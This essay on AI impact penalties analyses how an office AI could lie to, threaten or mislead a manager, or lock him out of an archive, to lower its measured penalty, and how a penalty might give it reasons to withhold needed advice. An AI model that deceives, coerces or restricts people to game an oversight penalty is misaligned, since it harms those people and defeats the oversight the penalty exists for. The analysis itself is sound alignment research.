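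He put the last premise as a question, asking how such a rule would distinguish a machine that makes someone break a vase at gunpoint from one that simply acts, after which the person decides to break a vase for some reason. Value judgements are a particular problem because an impact penalty is meant as a fallback in case the AI has learned the wrong values. If the penalty depends on the AI recognising acceptable influence, those wrong values can make the penalty fail too.

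Turner illustrated the difficulty with five ways of starting a small forest fire in California:

- lighting it in plain sight
- deliberately persuading someone to light it
- inciting someone without meaning to, though perhaps predictably
- starting a fairly complicated chain of events that convinces someone to light it
- causing it through a butterfly effect, a tiny disturbance that grows.

In every case the forest burns if the person acts and survives otherwise, so Turner saw no significant difference in responsibility if the cases are taken literally. He suspected that we see one because we are unsure what our actions will lead to. That explains the butterfly effect case, where nobody could foresee the fire. It explains persuasion less well, because a persuader can be as sure of the result as an arsonist. Persuasion differs from arson in that the person persuaded could have refused.

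### How much of the trade-off remains

Krakovna doubted the second premise. She argued that keeping people from acting is itself a large effect, so an AI penalized for everything people do in response to it might learn to avoid undue influence instead, which she thought would be good. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the AI a strong incentive to offset.

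He then considered comparing every event with a history in which the AI did nothing. Krakovna objected that an AI that deflected an asteroid would still have a reason to offset. In the comparison history, the asteroid has struck and people do nothing more, so anything people do after the deflection counts as a deviation.

In a later discussion, Krakovna and Turner narrowed their disagreement. Krakovna argued that under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the AI has no reason to restrict people after it has acted, because their reactions are by then part of the baseline. Before acting, it will prefer actions that people react to less. She considered this desirable, since the same preference discourages the AI from working through others. Turner agreed that a reasonable person with that preference would behave well, but he worried about an AI that restricts people in advance as much as it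 can.

A variant of the archive example shows when this would benefit the AI. Suppose the AI's job includes sending the manager a cost report, which would raise the chance that he clears the archive from 0.1 to 0.4. With exact rollouts, the penalty for the report is 0.3 × 0.729, or 0.219. But the AI could change the lock on the archive as it sends the report, so that he can't clear it at all. If the penalty counts only losses, it falls to zero. If it counts gains too, it falls to 0.073, because the lock removes the 0.1 chance that he would have cleared the archive anyway.

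Krakovna's objection holds if the measure also counts the manager's loss of access. The AI then leaves the door alone if that loss has a weight above 0.219, or above 0.146 if gains count as well. A measure that covers only the records gives the manager's access no weight. The incentive to restrict people therefore depends on what the designer measures, and is weaker than Turner's statement of the trade-off suggests. The incentive to use people is as strong as he said when the penalty ignores their decisions. It is harder to settle whether a rule can separate the two kinds of response.

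### Four messages with the same penalty

The AI could get the manager's signature with any of these messages:

- **Accurate advice.** The manager asks whether he needs the archive. The AI tells him what it costs, that nobody has opened it for years, and that some of the records exist nowhere else.
- **A selective but true account.** The AI mentions the cost and the years of disuse but not the missing copies.
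- **A false claim.** The AI tells him that scans of all the records exist.
- **A threat.** The AI tells him that it will stop paying the suppliers unless he signs.

If he signs by step 1 in all four cases, the movers come at step 4 and the penalty is 0.729. A purely causal penalty depends on how much the message changes the chance of the loss, and on nothing else about the message. Splitting the effect into paths doesn't help, because all of it passes through his decision in each case.

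When the responses differ, the penalty rises with the message's chance of success. If accurate advice convinces nine managers in ten and the threat convinces only five, the penalties are 0.656 for the advice and 0.365 for the threat. The threat gets a smaller penalty because it fails more often. A lie can get an even smaller one. If a salesman from the disposal firm would have told the manager the same lie one step later, the AI only brought the loss forward by one step, and its penalty is 0.073.

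### Candidate dividing lines

A designer who wants to treat the messages differently needs a further condition. The table shows which messages would carry a penalty under each of five candidate conditions, assuming the AI chose each message because it expected a signature.

| The AI pays only if | Accurate advice | Selective account | False claim | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It states a falsehood | no | no | yes | no |
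| It coerces him | no | no | no | yes |
| It bypasses his reasoning | no | yes | yes | no |
| It intends the result | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| He hasn't given free and informed consent | no | yes | yes | yes |

A rule against falsehoods does not cover the selective account. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by describing real recent crashes. A broader definition of deception covers any attempt to make people believe something the speaker thinks is false, even if the speaker's words are true. That would include the selective account if the AI left out the fact that there were no copies so that the manager would assume there were some. But the AI might have left it out because shorter messages had earned more reward in training, and then the definition would not apply. The threat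 involves no deception if the AI would carry it out.

The threat counts as coercion. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts a definition of coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. But someone who receives an honest warning may also have only one acceptable choice, for instance if fire inspectors are about to close the building unless someone clears the room. The rule therefore has to depend on who removed the alternatives, and even that can be unclear. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power over users who depend on it by hiding some results. An office AI could do the same by listing disposal firms but no warehouses.

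The test of bypassed reasoning comes from work on manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the persuader's goals are open and the person can weigh the evidence. A manipulator gets around the person's capacity to reason by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The test covers the false claim and, on a fair reading, the selective account. It misses the threat because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone under coercion can reason well and choose the only option left. It can also rule out influence that isn't clearly manipulative, such as graphic pictures of the damage smoking does, which may give a smoker no new information.

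Intent looks promising because two identical acts can have different purposes. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge supports them if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitation if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. By that test, the AI intends the signature after every message, including the accurate advice. The test also excuses Turner's third fire-starter, who predictably but unintentionally incited someone.

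Measuring intent is difficult too. Ashton's basic definition, which Carroll and colleagues describe, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. The archive AI benefits from the free floor. Whether it also benefits from the loss of the records depends on whether the definition treats the free floor and the loss as one result.

A more practical test follows from work by Kenton and others, who define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A designer could simulate a manager who ignores all messages and see whether the AI stops writing to him. That would show whether it writes in order to influence him, but not whether the influence is objectionable.

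*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses replacing intent with the foreseeability of harm, as in negligence law. Inaction rollouts already do something similar, since they penalize the loss that a simulation predicts. But harm can be as foreseeable after accurate advice as after a lie, so a foreseeability test brings back the causal penalty.

### What consent can and can't settle

The consent row is the most sensible in the table. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion when the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion when the person knows but doesn't agree. If the person doesn't know, the influence is covert, which they consider close to a requirement for manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

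How much the person has to know is less clear. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective that the system hides from them. By this definition, even accurate advice could count as manipulation if the manager doesn't know that the AI earns reward for free floor space. Telling him would be an easy improvement, but openness isn't always enough. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips, which can manipulate people without being especially covert.

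A larger problem is that consent only covers the person who gives it. Suppose someone hears an honest case for burning down a forest, agrees with it and lights the fire. That person's choice was free and informed, so the persuader would incur no penalty, even though the people who live there never agreed to the fire. The archive case could be similar if former employees need the records to prove their pension rights. The manager's consent is a reason not to penalize the AI for overriding him, but it doesn't excuse the former employees' loss.

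A designer could instead judge influence by whether it harms people, but would still have to choose a baseline. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition in which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. For a system that recommends posts, "without it" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform. They add that people's views also shift without any system, perhaps becoming more polarised, so calling that shift harmless is a political judgement.

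### Free and informed acts in criminal law

Criminal courts have to decide when one person answers for harm that another person chose to do. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's influential answer, in *Causation in the Law*, is that a later act normally breaks the causal chain if it is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two people aren't acting together. The House of Lords followed this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), where a man supplied a drug to someone who then injected it and died. According to WLR Daily's report, the court held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter if the person who died was a fully informed and responsible adult.

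In the archive example, this principle gives much the same results as the consent test. The manager's decision breaks the causal chain if the AI advised him accurately, but not if it lied to him or threatened him. If the AI gave him a selective account, the result depends on how much he must know for his decision to count as informed. Turner's step-by-step formula resembles Hart and Honoré's principle without its conditions, because it treats every human decision as free and informed.

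Honoré defends the principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* (2001). If responsibility had no such limit, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible, and people would lose part of their sense of who they are. This is a good reason not to treat every decision the manager makes as partly the AI's. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the two ideas behind Hart and Honoré's theory, that people pick out abnormal events and deliberate choices as causes. This evidence is about how people assign responsibility, and a rule that matched their judgements could still give an AI bad incentives.

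The conditions are also hard to apply. *The Doctrine of Causation* points out that nobody asked the Lords in *Kennedy* to decide when an act is free, deliberate and informed, and they assumed that the act in that case was. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) calls it odd that their model of a free choice was one made by an addict craving a drug.

The article also discusses *Field*, in which a man who stood to inherit from another man secretly drugged him for months to make him doubt his sanity. He then encouraged the victim to drink a large amount of whisky, and the victim died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. The trial judge told the jury that giving the drink could be a cause of death unless the victim knew that it was meant to kill him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. The article objects that the victim knew exactly what he was drinking. If not knowing someone's aim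 made a choice uninformed, the manager's choice would be uninformed even after the most accurate advice, unless the AI had mentioned its reward.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach, which treats responsibility as a matter of degree. The more predictable someone's response is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain. It also matters how strong a push the person needed and whether the earlier actor intended the response. In *Field*, months of secret drugging had made the drinking predictable. This approach would suit an AI that wears a manager down with many messages, each harmless by itself. As the basis for a penalty, however, it comes close to the causal approach, and it gives the wrong result for the accurate message. Sensible people predictably follow good advice, so the AI would be held most responsible for giving it.

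Criminal law can accept this because it limits liability in other ways. Honoré explains that causing harm creates legal responsibility only if the law treats that kind of conduct as unlawful or as a source of liability. An impact penalty has no such condition, so it applies to helpful conduct too. The law also has separate rules for accomplices, which can make someone liable for encouraging a crime even if the person who commits it acts freely. A designer who copied only the rule on causation would therefore excuse Turner's deliberate persuader, whom a court could convict as an accomplice.

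Plaintiffs in the United States are now raising related questions about chatbots in court. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother's lawsuit alleging that the design of OpenAI's chatbot led to her daughter's death. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more complaints against the company, two of which allege months of psychological manipulation. These claims are unproven, and they don't yet show how courts will apply the law of causation to a chatbot.

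### An assistant whose job is to advise

Without a workable line between kinds of influence, a designer might apply the full penalty and hold the AI responsible for everything people do because of its messages. Carroll and colleagues discuss proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, and reply that many systems are useful only because they influence people. For example, a system that chooses the order of maths exercises has to change what students believe, and students can reasonably ask it to.

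An office assistant illustrates the drawback. Suppose the manager asks it for advice, and it gets a reward of 1 for a clear answer and 0.4 for a vague one. A clear answer raises the chance that he makes a change by 0.8, and a vague one raises it by 0.1. The penalty weight β is 10, which is enough to protect the archive when rollouts are exact and the discount factors match.

| Question | Measured size of the change | Clear answer | Vague answer | No answer |
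|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper to buy | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Whether to move a team to another floor | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Whether to clear the archive | 0.729 | −4.83 | −0.33 | 0 |

The AI gives a clear answer about paper, a vague one about the team and none about the archive, where the manager most needs advice. Lowering β would make the AI say more but would also weaken the protection against persuasion.

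If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the AI also has a reason to agree with him. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he will clear the archive, and a warning about the missing copies would reduce that to 20%. The penalty for the warning is 0.7 × 0.729 = 0.510, while the penalty for agreeing with him is at most 0.073. If only losses counted, the warning would incur no penalty. A penalty on losses alone therefore suits an adviser better, although it lacks the protection against disabling the off-switch that Turner and colleagues wanted.

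The designer could instead exempt accurate advice that people have asked for. Someone would then have to check the advice for errors and omissions. The AI would also gain by prompting people to ask, perhaps by suggesting a question about storage costs to the manager.

### Asking before a recommendation

The AI could also ask permission before making any recommendation that could have a large impact. Krakovna thought letting an agent ask about effects outside its approved list would improve whitelisting. Asking permission works well for objects, because "May I move this vase?" doesn't usually change what the person wants done with the vase. But asking "May I recommend that you clear the archive?" already makes the recommendation. The manager may be persuaded before he gives permission, and a selective account can mislead him as easily in a question as in a statement.

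His answer may also be poor evidence that the influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues warn that people can be wrong about how a system influences them, and that asking whether it has influenced them can prompt them to say yes. They see more promise in asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. The manager could decide, before the AI has anything to recommend, which subjects he wants advice on and what it must always disclose about irreversible steps. His later approval would be weaker evidence, because a message that changed his values would also have changed the standard he judges it by.

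The AI could also ask somebody else. Suppose a misleading message would persuade the manager 60% of the time, and a colleague who has to approve the contract would wrongly approve it 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the archive is lost 12% of the time. If the colleague reads only the AI's summary and is misled whenever the manager is, the archive is still lost 60% of the time, so she needs her own source of facts, such as the archive's catalogue. It would be better to ask the former employees who need the records for their pensions, since they know what they would lose and the manager can't consent for them.
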